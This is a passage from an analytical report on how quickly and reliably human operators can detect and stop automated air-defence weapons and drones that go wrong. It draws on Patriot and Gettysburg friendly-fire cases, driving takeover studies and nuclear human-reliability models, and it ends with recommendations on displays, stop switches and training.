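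The calculated shares also assume a perfectly rational operator. An operator who is bored or biased towards the machine would contribute less, while one who underrates it would have more influence and might do more damage as a result.

### Hawley's reading of the Patriot record

John Hawley had warned the Army about much of this before the 2003 accidents, in a 1992 paper that applied research on automation to air defence and argued for caution in using Patriot's automatic mode. He recalls that the warning had no effect. After the invasion of Iraq, a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot there.

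In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley interprets the panic as the crew scrambling to get back into the loop. The operators have to use part of that minute to work out what the system has been doing before they can judge whether to intervene.

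He attributes this mainly to what he calls the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. Patriot's software handles clear cases well but ambiguous ones badly, so people have to handle those. Operators would stay in practice if the system needed constant help, and would be unnecessary if it never failed. Patriot works well enough that crews lose their skills and their suspicion, but they still need both from time to time.

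The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War and then cut its crews' experience level and training, which made this problem worse. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In this report's terms, such a battery is human-supervised, but its correction time is so long that nobody stops it when it fails.

Two shoot-downs are too few to separate the effect of inattentive crews from the effects of overly broad software criteria, missing identification codes and a faulty radio network. The crew that shot down the Tornado was watching its screen and decided within about a minute, so its problem was believing the display. Hawley's theory is better at explaining why nobody questioned that display. The theory also carries more weight because he gave his warning in 1992, before the accidents.

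He still wants automatic fire for saturation attacks, when operators who trust the system too little could hold it back. But crews need to know which situations the software handles badly. He calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation."

### How far the laboratory results carry over to crews under attack

A trained crew may not do much better than the participants in the flight simulator, even though they had only ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake. The best evidence for this comes from the wartime radar observers, who were trained and at war, and whose declining performance prompted the laboratory research. The finding that experts also show automation bias is further reason for doubt.

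The experiments probably overestimate how often weapon crews would notice a failure. The simulator's computer missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes, so participants were constantly reminded that it made mistakes. A weapon operator may go an entire career without seeing the system make one. The experimental faults were also plainly visible on a gauge, and participants did not have to judge whether the display itself was accurate.

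During an attack, the crew is no longer bored, and much of the slow decline that Mackworth measured disappears. But the crew now has several urgent tasks at once, and the simulator's participants stopped checking under that same condition. The soldiers interviewed by Drzymala and colleagues also described "attentional tunnelling", in which an operator fixes on one puzzling piece of information and neglects everything else. They said a cluttered screen or a hectic situation makes it worse.

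An attack also changes what a sensible operator expects to see. In the worked example above, one object in five was an enemy, and an operator as good as the machine vetoed 77 percent of the wrong engagements. If four objects in five are enemies, the same operator with the same information vetoes only 43 percent. For the operator with half the machine's sensitivity, the share falls from 22 percent to less than 1 percent. The watch team on Gettysburg was in this position when the jets came back, because it expected missiles and had reason to.

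## How long does it take to stop the right weapon once something looks wrong?

People usually react within one to three seconds if they get a clear signal and already know what to do, but they often need minutes if they first have to work out what is wrong. The 16-missile launcher from the damage model is empty after one minute, so its operator will usually have to stop it before fully understanding the fault. Stopping it that early is easy to justify if stopping is safe, but a crew under attack could lose its ship by switching off a weapon that was working.

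### Reacting to an alarm

The best measurements come from driving simulators, where researchers let the car drive itself and time how long people take to brake or steer after an alarm sounds or a hazard appears. Driving differs from air defence, but in both jobs a person supervises a machine that usually works and can override it with a simple action.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which understates how much individual reactions vary because it measures only the spread between averages. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while drivers with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20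 seconds, presumably because they had no need to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which separates the effect of one change from everything else:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
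| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An alarm instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| An alarm with sound instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

One earlier takeover made drivers a full second faster. A weapon operator facing a first real failure may never have had that practice.

Estimates of how much an alarm helps differ widely. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alarms with takeover times 64.7 percent shorter, a far larger effect than 0.58 seconds. The benefit probably depends on how visible the hazard is without the alarm. But a machine can only sound an alarm for a failure it detects, and a weapon that has misidentified a friendly jet as a missile has not detected its error.

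Nearly all of these experiments used simulators, and takeover times in real cars can differ substantially, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. People take much longer when nothing is urgent. In one experiment, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

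The danger also continues after the person takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the car came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Among drivers who braked, the average safety margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A weapon's correction time likewise includes the delay between the operator touching the control and the firing stopping.

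### Failures without an alarm

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested how people react when automation fails without warning. Participants watched a simulated car drive itself round a bend. After a few seconds, the steering went slightly or badly wrong, and they had to pull a lever behind the wheel to take over.

The researchers varied how soon the car would leave the road if nobody acted. Their results fit a simple line:

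average reaction time ≈ 0.64 × time available − 0.33 seconds

With 2 seconds available, people took about 1 second to react, and with 5 seconds available they took almost 3. They used about two-thirds of each extra second and kept the rest as a safety margin. They responded to how bad the failure looked, which works on a road, where a gentle drift is less urgent. But on a radar screen, a misidentified aircraft may look no more alarming than a correctly identified one.

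About 61 percent of the variation in the drivers' safety margins came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35 percent came from differences between people. A military that selected only its fastest operators would therefore still see correction times vary widely.

These figures are a best case, because the steering malfunctioned in every trial and the drivers knew to watch for it. People do worse when failures are less predictable. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes an experiment in which automation switched off without warning and 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane.

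In another simulator study, *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 drivers each faced six failures in which the car did not recognise a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds, several times longer than the average takeover time, but the drivers did nothing in 14.5 percent of the events. They missed hazards more often at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

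Looking at the hazard does not guarantee a reaction either. In a test-track experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and 21 of them crashed with their eyes on the object. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the automation, so they probably assumed the car would deal with it. An operator could similarly watch a gun lock onto a friendly helicopter and assume it would not fire.

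An average reaction time excludes people who never act, so it doesn't account for the failures in which a launcher would fire all its munitions.

### Working out what is wrong

Drivers in these experiments already knew to brake or steer, but operators of complex machines often have to find the cause of a problem before they know what to do about it.

At Three Mile Island, the emergency stop worked, and the reactor shut itself down almost at once. But its core was still producing heat and needed water, so the operators had to find out why the water was not reaching it. They took eight minutes to find one closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that was stuck open. Scharre reports that the control room had some 2,000 alarms. Several indicators were wrong, and the operators could not tell which. Some of their actions made the accident worse, including cutting back the emergency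 cooling water because a gauge indicated there was already too much.

On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to trace their strange readings to a ruptured oxygen tank. In the annotated transcript *Day 3, part 2* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2015), the controller responsible for the spacecraft's power reports "instrumentation funnies" within a minute of the explosion. More than four minutes after the explosion, the flight director is still asking whether the instruments are at fault.

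This suspicion was reasonable, because a sensor in the same tank had failed earlier that day and the crew had seen similar electrical alarms before. *Moonport*, a NASA history, recounts that the controllers then looked for a break in the wiring between the fuel cells and the rest of the spacecraft. They did not see that the damaged tank was empty until they switched power to its instruments. The empty tank fitted the crew's report of something venting into space.

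A missile crew would face the questions in the same order. If a friendly symbol appears where the screen had shown a missile, the crew first has to decide which symbol to believe. The more false alarms the crew has seen, the more likely it is to assume the display is wrong.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows that a quick and correct diagnosis may not be enough to prevent an accident. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they raised its nose until it stalled, and they did not recognise the stall in time to recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

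The aircraft's stall warning made the stall harder to recognise. At very low speeds, the computers rejected the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The pilots could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

Notorious accidents make diagnosis look slower than it usually is, because faults that a crew fixes in 20 seconds are rarely written about. But these accidents resemble the dangerous weapon failures in an important way, because the people in charge could not trust their displays.

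### What nuclear engineers assume about operators

The nuclear industry has tried to put numbers on this problem for more than 40 years. The first widely used ones came from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It estimates the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed a problem some time after clear alarms have gone off:

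| Time since the alarms | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |
| 60 minutes | 0.01% |

Swain and Guttmann relied largely on expert judgement, so the table is a planning tool rather than a measurement. A reactor also has far more parts to check than a missile launcher. Still, they assumed that a crew would not diagnose a problem in the first minute, which is all the time the launcher's operator has.

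A 1984 method called Human Cognitive Reliability starts from the median time that crews need for a task, T½, and estimates the chance that a crew has still not responded at time t:

P(t) = exp(−[(t/T½ − c)/a]^b)

The constants a, b and c depend on whether the crew is carrying out a practised routine, following a written procedure or reasoning from scratch. Suppose that in each case half of all crews stop the launcher within 30 seconds. The chance that a crew takes longer than 60 seconds, so that the launcher fires everything, is then about 2 percent for a practised routine, 12 percent for a written procedure and 19 percent for reasoning from scratch, because response times vary much more among crews that have to reason from scratch. Later simulator experiments did not support three separate curves, so these figures are only illustrative. Analysts now generally fit a curve to times from real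 crews.

German practice is to design reactors so that operators need not take any protective action in the first 30 minutes after a fault begins. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly expects automatic systems to handle faults that need a response within about half an hour. Operators may act sooner, and usually do, but the plant's safety case cannot depend on their doing so.

No human-supervised weapon could meet such a standard, because its operator has only seconds to act. The standard also depends on an automatic system that can make the plant safe while people think. A reactor's shutdown system does this, even if the reactor needs cooling afterwards, but an air-defence gun in the middle of an attack has no equally safe state.

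American nuclear plants also changed their emergency procedures after Three Mile Island. Operators used to have to identify the accident before they could choose the right procedure. The newer procedures are based on symptoms, such as falling pressure, so operators can respond before they know the cause. A standing order to cease fire first and investigate afterwards works the same way. Whether a weapon crew should have one depends on how much harm ceasing fire would do.

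### When to stop without knowing the cause

Suppose an operator believes there is a probability p that the weapon is engaging a wrong target. If the operator lets it continue, the expected harm is p times the harm of an unintended engagement, H_u. If the operator stops it, there is a probability of 1 − p that the target was a real threat, and the expected harm is 1 − p times the harm of letting that threat through, H_t. Stopping is the better choice when

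p × H_u > (1 − p) × H_t

which is the same as

p > H_t / (H_u + H_t)

If attacking by mistake and letting a real threat through would do equal harm, the operator should stop the weapon when a mistake is more likely than not. If letting the threat through would be ten times worse, the operator should stop it only when the probability of a mistake is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

| Harm of a threat let through, compared with an unintended engagement | Stop if the probability of a mistake is above |
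|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 9% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Ten times as bad | 91% |
| One hundred times as bad | 99% |

The first row might describe an armed drone on patrol in peacetime. The third might describe a warship with a crew of several hundred, firing at what could be a missile or a two-seat jet. A vague doubt justifies stopping the drone but not the ship's gun.

When mistakes are rare, an operator needs a great deal of evidence to reach a 91 percent probability that one is happening. Suppose one engagement in 10,000 is a mistake, and the operator hears a radio call to cease fire that is 1,000 times more likely during a mistaken engagement than a correct one. The probability of a mistake rises from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent, still far below the level needed to stop. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 99 percent. The formula can therefore justify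 ignoring one strong warning, and the operator may then wait too long for a second.

The threshold falls from 91 to 67 percent if a second defence would stop four out of five of the missiles that get through, because letting one through is then effectively twice as bad as a wrong engagement rather than ten times as bad. It also falls from 91 to 67 percent if a faulty weapon would go on to make five wrong engagements, while a working one would face only one real threat.

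A short pause gives up less protection than a full stop if there is still time to resume. But a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two miles to a ship in about 11 seconds, so pausing a Phalanx for five seconds after it opens fire at that range would use up nearly half of the remaining time. The same pause makes almost no difference while the missile is still 10 miles away. So the best time to stop a weapon is often before it fires, although that is when the operator has the least evidence that anything is wrong.

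No operator will do this calculation during an attack, but a commander could do it beforehand and tell the crew how much doubt is enough to stop the weapon. The commander knows what other defences are available and whether friendly aircraft are due back. The formula treats all harm as interchangeable, which many people would object to if the likely victims of a mistake were civilians and the threat was to soldiers.

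### One operator, many weapons

So far the operator has had one weapon to watch. An operator with several also has to find the right one to stop while the others still need attention.

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a way to estimate it in 2003. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. The estimate is

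fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can work alone for 110 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can deal with 11 other drones before returning to the first, for a total of 12.

This assumes that the drones are all alike, do not affect each other and need help at perfectly spaced intervals. It also assumes that the operator always knows which drone needs help and can switch to it instantly. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell dropped some of these assumptions in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). In their simulation, the number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67 percent once they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Most of that waiting occurred because the operator had not realised that a drone needed help.

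Cummings and Mitchell also considered drones that act unless the operator objects, as human-supervised weapons do. For these drones, the estimate still fell by 36 percent, which would cut the 12 drones in the example above to about 8. The earlier reduction would cut them to about 4.

Fan-out is a poor guide to safety because it measures how many machines a person can keep usefully busy. A launcher that has begun firing at friendly aircraft every 4 seconds has a neglect time of 4 seconds at most. If the operator needs 10 seconds to stop it, the formula gives 4/10 + 1 = 1.4, so one person can safely supervise only one launcher. The same person might manage a dozen launchers for months before one failed.

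### Alerts that have to wait

Fan-out also leaves out what happens when several weapons need attention at once. Queueing theory models this directly.

Suppose alerts reach an operator at random times, each takes 10 seconds on average to deal with, and the operator takes them in order. If the handling times also vary randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution), this is an M/M/1 queue, the simplest standard model. The load, ρ, is the share of the time that the operator is busy. The average wait before the operator even looks at an alert is

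average wait = 10 seconds × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The table applies this to the 16-missile launcher, assuming that the launcher sends an alert at its first wrong engagement and that the operator stops the launcher as soon as they finish dealing with that alert.

| Operator's load | Alerts per minute | Average wait | Average time until the launcher stops firing, ignoring the magazine limit | Chance that it fires all 16 missiles | Average wrong engagements |
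|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 5% | 5 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 seconds | 50 seconds | 30% | 9 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 90 seconds | 100 seconds | 55% | 12 |

The wait grows much faster than the workload. When an operator goes from being busy 80 percent of the time to 90 percent, only one more alert arrives every 100 seconds, but the average wait more than doubles. An operator who is busy half the time looks underused, so a commander short of staff would be tempted to assign that operator more weapons.

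If each weapon sends an alert every two minutes on average, six weapons produce a load of 50 percent. Twelve weapons, the number from the fan-out formula, would raise it to 100 percent, at which the queue in this model grows without limit. The formula gives a higher number because it assumes that alerts never coincide.

Sorting the alerts by importance greatly shortens the wait for urgent ones. If the operator finishes the current alert and then goes straight to any report of a wrong engagement, the average wait for such a report falls to 5, 8 or 9 seconds at the three loads, provided such reports are rare. But this requires a way to identify the important alerts. If a weapon misidentifies its target as an enemy missile and hits it, it will report a success or report nothing.

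The model assumes that alerts arrive independently, which isn't true when launchers share a fault. Ten launchers that fail together send ten alerts at once, and the operator has to stop the launchers one at a time, as in the earlier example. A single command that stops all ten avoids this queue, but it also stops any that are working.

Pressing a button takes a second, but deciding whether to stop every weapon is hard when only one is faulty. Suppose the operator knows that one of ten weapons is firing at friendly aircraft but cannot tell which. Each weapon then has a 10 percent chance of being the faulty one. If letting a threat through is ten times as bad as a wrong engagement, the operator should stop a weapon only when the chance that it is faulty exceeds 91 percent, so all ten should keep firing while the operator looks for the faulty one. If letting a threat through is only one-tenth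 as bad, the threshold falls to 9 percent, and the operator should stop all ten immediately.

### Swarms in the field

The best-known trials with very large groups of robots were part of OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran until 2021. It aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots in cities. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell, one commander supervised a swarm of more than 100.

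In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker used body-worn sensors to estimate that commander's workload during the missions. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. One person could manage so many robots mainly by giving orders to groups, such as telling several drones to watch a building, and relying on software for the details.

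A few minutes of overload is a good result for a reconnaissance mission lasting hours, but it would be much less reassuring for armed drones, because the launcher in the damage model can fire everything it has in one minute. Commanding a group also differs from supervising its members. A commander who tells 20 drones to watch a building can see whether they are watching it but may not notice that one of them has misidentified something.

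Combat use has been more modest. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used swarming software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones and a crew of three. Such a mission would previously have needed nine people, but there was still usually one person for every drone. The company had tested the software with up to 25 drones.

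In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition with $100 million in prizes for software that would let a commander direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicles in plain language. Such software could make it faster to stop a group of drones, because the commander could say what to stop instead of finding each drone on a screen. But stopping them would then also depend on the software interpreting the order correctly.

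The most important measurement here is how long one supervisor takes to find and stop one misbehaving drone among many. Neither the study of the Fort Campbell trial nor the reports from Ukraine give this time. An exercise could easily measure it by secretly giving one unarmed drone the wrong target and timing the supervisor's response.

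## How should displays, stop controls and training be designed?

Most of the correction time passes before anyone reaches for a stop control, so giving operators better information usually saves more time than improving the control. Some of the most useful changes are simple, such as warning a crew that an order will make the weapon fire, or that its identification system has failed. The evidence for these changes comes more from accidents and expert judgement than from timed trials with weapon crews.

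### Showing the firing mode

In the second Patriot accident of 2003, the tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" and a battery in automatic mode fired. The order came from battalion headquarters, so a label reading "automatic" on the battery's own screen might not have prevented this. Everyone who can give such an order needs to see the mode, and preferably also what the order will do. For example, if a track already meets the firing criteria, the screen could warn that the launcher will fire as soon as it is ready.

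*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a study for UNIDIR, cites research recommending that displays show the current mode and the limits of what the automation can handle. It also cites early studies of self-driving cars, in which drivers crashed because they thought the car was more automated than it was. The Patriot director, by contrast, thought the system was less automated than it was.

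People easily stop noticing a permanent label, so a warning that appears only when an order is about to cause a launch would be harder to miss.

### When a broken identification system makes friends look hostile

Investigators of the Gettysburg accident blamed "expectation and false belief" that the ship's data link and identification system were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). When an aircraft does not answer an identification challenge, the crew needs to know whether it is more likely that the aircraft is hostile or that the equipment has failed.

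Suppose one approaching object in five is hostile, and hostile objects never answer identification queries. If the system works and 99 percent of friendly aircraft answer, a silent object has a 96 percent chance of being hostile. If a fault loses half of the friendly replies, that chance is only 33 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat a silent object as if the chance were still 96 percent.

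The display should therefore distinguish "no reply" from "system not working", and mark every track that the fault affects. That would also help a new shift that missed the handover briefing. But a warning works poorly for a fault that lasts for weeks, as Gettysburg's did, because the crew gets used to seeing it. A commander could instead require a second form of identification until the fault is fixed, although this takes time that a ship under attack may not have.

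### Alerts when sources disagree, and alarm overload

Software could also compare sources and raise an alert when they conflict. In the Gettysburg accident, the strike group's legal officer noticed the conflict, but a software alert might have warned the person about to fire.

It is hard to design a useful alert for mistaken engagements because they are rare. If one engagement in 10,000 is a mistake, and an alert catches 90 percent of mistakes but also goes off in 1 percent of correct engagements, the crew will get more than 100 false alerts for each genuine one and will reasonably learn to ignore them. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-alert rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 correct engagements.

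Alarm overload can also occur when every alarm is genuine. One failed power supply may set off dozens of alarms, and the crew then has to find the one that matters, as the operators at Three Mile Island had to. Designers can group alarms that have the same cause and hold back minor ones during an attack. They can also limit disagreement alerts to tracks that the weapon is about to engage.

### Finding out what the last shot hit

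Aegis already gives its crews a real-time "kill assessment" after a missile engagement, according to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. This helps a crew decide whether to fire again at the same target. It is much less useful for revealing a mistake, because destroying a friendly jet would also count as a kill.

The report would be more useful if the system checked whether anything friendly disappeared at the same moment. If an aircraft on the shared air picture stops transmitting just as a missile reaches its target, the system could alert the crew and suggest holding fire. The alert would come too late for the first aircraft and, with a fast-firing launcher, for several more. It would help most with weapons that fire slowly or rarely encounter a second wrong target.

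### A source that does not share the weapon's errors

An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion cannot catch its mistakes, as the earlier calculation with two detectors showed. Separate evidence can come from a camera, a second radar or a voice link to friendly aircraft, but not from a second screen fed by the same tracking software.

Pilots are an underused source of friendly-fire warnings. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but neither it nor a plain call to stop shooting helps if the person who can stop the weapon isn't listening to that channel. Sending these calls directly to that person would remove a step and shorten the correction time. An enemy could imitate such a call, so the crew would also need a quick way to verify it.

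Even good evidence on a display does not help an operator who has stopped looking at it. Puscas describes a British proposal to keep operators alert by having them search for particular objects or examine anomalies. One expert she interviewed suggested text messages that prompt the operator to check the system, while another thought that only meaningful work would help. In the flight-simulator experiments described earlier, other tasks drew people's attention away from the automation. The extra tasks should therefore involve checking the weapon itself, for example by comparing a sample of its identifications with the camera picture.

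### Showing the evidence behind a classification

An operator who suspects a mistake needs to know why the weapon classified the object as it did. The crew that shot down the British Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. A display could also have shown that the object had not answered an identification challenge and that its descent had triggered the classification. If the radar had tracked it for several minutes of level flight, that history would have been strong evidence that it was not a missile.

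Showing operators more data can also mislead them. Puscas attributes the misidentification of Iran Air Flight 655 partly to an overly complex display on USS Vincennes, which gave the crew the false impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship. Simplifying the display is only a partial solution. Many specialists object that a simple display often hides a system's complexity without reducing it.

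Experiments offer some support for showing operators how uncertain a system is. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator an imperfect aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the others could see its confidence at each moment. The second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working. A weapon operator also has to reverse a decision after a wrong engagement begins.

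*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes research by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which people checked the underlying information less carefully when the automation also chose a course of action for them. A weapon in automatic mode always does this, so its operator may neglect the evidence even if the screen presents it well. The paper also cites work by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, who found that people can manage imperfect automation if someone has told them how it tends to fail. Automation that was right less than 75 percent of the time was worse than no automation.

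A confidence display works only if the software reports lower confidence when it is wrong. The image-recognition networks that classified static as animals did not report lower confidence for those errors.

Explanations from machine-learning systems have a similar problem. Puscas notes that one widely used explanation technique has at times proved unreliable, and a convincing but false explanation could strengthen misplaced trust. She also distinguishes transparency, which shows what a system is doing now, from explanations of what it has already done. She writes that Patriot operators in 2003 had ten seconds to veto an engagement, while the British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Either would have been enough time to use a few key facts, but not a long explanation. Detailed explanations are more useful after an engagement, when a crew can learn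 from them how the system makes mistakes.

### One action that stops everything

The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* that a supervisor needs a working way to intervene, through either a communication link or physical controls, as well as an understanding of the situation and enough time to act.

Air-defence crews have several ways to order a stop, including "break engage", "hold fire" and "cease fire", and having to choose between them may cause delay. In American usage, missiles already in flight may continue to their targets after "cease fire", whereas "hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop those missiles if it can.

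A crew that suspects friendly fire should not have to choose between blocking further launches and aborting missiles in flight. A single control could do both, aborting every missile that can still respond. It should work the same way in every mode, so that a crew that is mistaken about the mode can still use it correctly. The crew would still need a separate control to call off one engagement and leave the rest of the defence running.

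### The firing switch on Aegis ships

American warships have had a physical firing-inhibit switch for decades. Schneider (1987), in *VLS*, describes the one on the Mk 41 vertical launcher, which stores missiles upright below deck with each one already connected to its firing circuits. A key-operated switch called Launch Enable controls whether those circuits are complete. It works as follows:

1. While the switch is off, relays in the launcher physically interrupt the circuits needed for a launch.
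2. When the captain or the tactical action officer authorises firing, someone turns the key in the combat information centre. This sends a signal that closes the relays.
3. Further relays then close at the right points in each missile's launch sequence.
4. Turning the switch off at any point before launch stops every launch in the system. The ship's computers can then make the missiles safe.

The switch can stop the launcher even if the targeting software does not detect its own error. If the relays need a continuous signal to stay closed, as the description suggests, a cut cable would also stop the launcher. The launcher reports the state of the switch to the ship's weapons control systems, so the crew can confirm that the circuits are open. This is much more reassuring than a light showing only that someone had pressed a button.

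Schneider was technical director of the launcher's programme office, so his praise for its safety is not impartial. But the principle is sound, and the Navy tested the system extensively before the first ships deployed with it.

Gettysburg carries this type of launcher. Turning the key within about a minute after the first missile left would have prevented the second launch, but it would not have brought back a missile in flight. It would also have kept the crew from firing more than 100 missiles of several types in the middle of an attack, which helps explain why a crew might hesitate.

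### Hardwired and remote stops

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired launch switch | All further launches from the launcher | Missiles in flight and the ship's guns | Nobody turns it in time |
| Hold-fire command in software | Further launches and, if the design allows, missiles in flight | Anything outside that software's control | The fault that caused the error may also block the command |
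| In-flight abort | A missile that has already left | The next launch, unless the controls are linked | The crew realises too late, or the missile cannot receive the command |
| Radio stop for a drone | Further attacks by that drone | Munitions it has already released | Jamming, or a drone that rejects the command |

To make the in-flight abort easier to use, a display could show each missile's remaining flight time, so that the crew knows how long it has to decide.

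A drone has to check that a remote stop command is genuine, because otherwise an enemy could disarm it by radio. But this check could make the drone reject a real command if the message is damaged or the code is outdated. A wired switch in a guarded room avoids this problem, but a drone can't be controlled that way.

Links can also fail inside a ship. If the Mk 41 launcher loses contact with a weapons control system and the backup channel fails too, it automatically makes safe and powers down the missiles that were communicating with that system. Any remotely supervised weapon should also have a second channel for the stop command, and the weapon itself should send the operator a reply. Without that reply, the operator cannot tell whether the weapon has stopped or the link has failed.

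### Who may stop the weapon?

On Gettysburg and in its strike group, people who suspected a mistake did not stop the firing. A rule letting anyone on watch halt the weapon, but only a senior officer restart it, would remove the time spent convincing that officer to stop. This rule suits a base with several layers of defence, or a drone on patrol, because a short, unnecessary stop does little harm there.

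Letting any operator disable the whole system is risky on a warship under missile attack, since one nervous sailor could leave the ship exposed. A compromise is to let any operator stop a single engagement but reserve the switch that disables everything for the captain and the tactical action officer. If an operator stopped one shot by mistake, the ship's other missiles and guns could still engage the threat.

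Formal authority is not enough if people fear using it. Officers faced blame after both the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents. The Navy relieved Gettysburg's captain in January 2025 and has not published what happened to the others. But during an attack, crews also fear letting a missile through, and that fear may be stronger because their own lives depend on the decision.

A commander can tell the crew beforehand how much doubt justifies a stop and promise not to punish anyone who acts on that guidance in good faith. Puscas cites British research arguing that an organisation's culture should not discourage people from questioning a system. Such a culture is difficult to maintain in a military that rewards decisiveness, and crews will have little reason to trust the promise once someone gets into trouble for stopping a weapon that was working.

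### How much training does a supervisor need?

Hawley exaggerates only slightly when he says that an ill-trained crew makes a weapon fully automatic in practice. An untrained operator can still turn a key to stop the weapon when a pilot shouts over the radio, but an operator who cannot tell a wrong engagement from a right one will do so only after someone else has noticed the mistake. Hawley complains that the military's requirement for "positive human control" has sometimes meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station."

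The Army's own investigators were equally blunt about the crews of 2003. They called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard", and criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley and colleagues compared how long operators trained before they qualified:

| Operator | Time to qualify, as of 2006 |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months, much of it on maintenance |
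| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months, including time in a unit |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months |

One estimate is that a complex job requires at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to reach the lowest level of expertise. The comparison with the Israeli programme does not prove that longer training prevents friendly fire, because it includes no error rates. The Israeli programme also differs in giving its operators regular practical exams, and anyone who fails loses the right to serve on alert.

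### Drills with hidden faults

The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot training include "unbriefed surprises", meaning faults that trainees do not know about in advance. Such drills let operators practise handling failures they might otherwise never see. The driving experiments suggest that even one earlier takeover helps.

Trainers need to vary the faults they simulate, not just replay the 2003 accidents. Hawley and colleagues warn that a surprise becomes routine once it enters the standard programme, and crews then learn to recognise that one fault. Trainers also need to run many drills with no faults, so that trainees cannot assume something is wrong. Afterwards, they need to explain which signs the crew missed, because unsupervised practice teaches much less.

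Training should teach crews to distrust the weapon in specific situations rather than in general. A Patriot crew might learn that the software handles most ballistic missiles well but can produce false tracks when there is electromagnetic interference. Manufacturers and the military must therefore find the system's weaknesses and tell crews about them. Hawley and colleagues are not sure that even well-prepared operators can adjust their trust this precisely in combat.

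Practising on a real weapon carries risk. The Mk 41 launcher has a simulation mode that lets the crew introduce artificial faults while the launch circuits stay inactive. Schneider warns against ever connecting missile simulators to a launcher that also holds live missiles, because the launcher cannot distinguish the two.

### Practice in manual operation

Operators of older weapons learned by starting with easy engagements and working up to hard ones. Automation takes over many of the easy ones, so a new operator may have little chance to learn how a normal engagement develops. Hawley and colleagues consider it an open question whether crews should first train on a less automated system.

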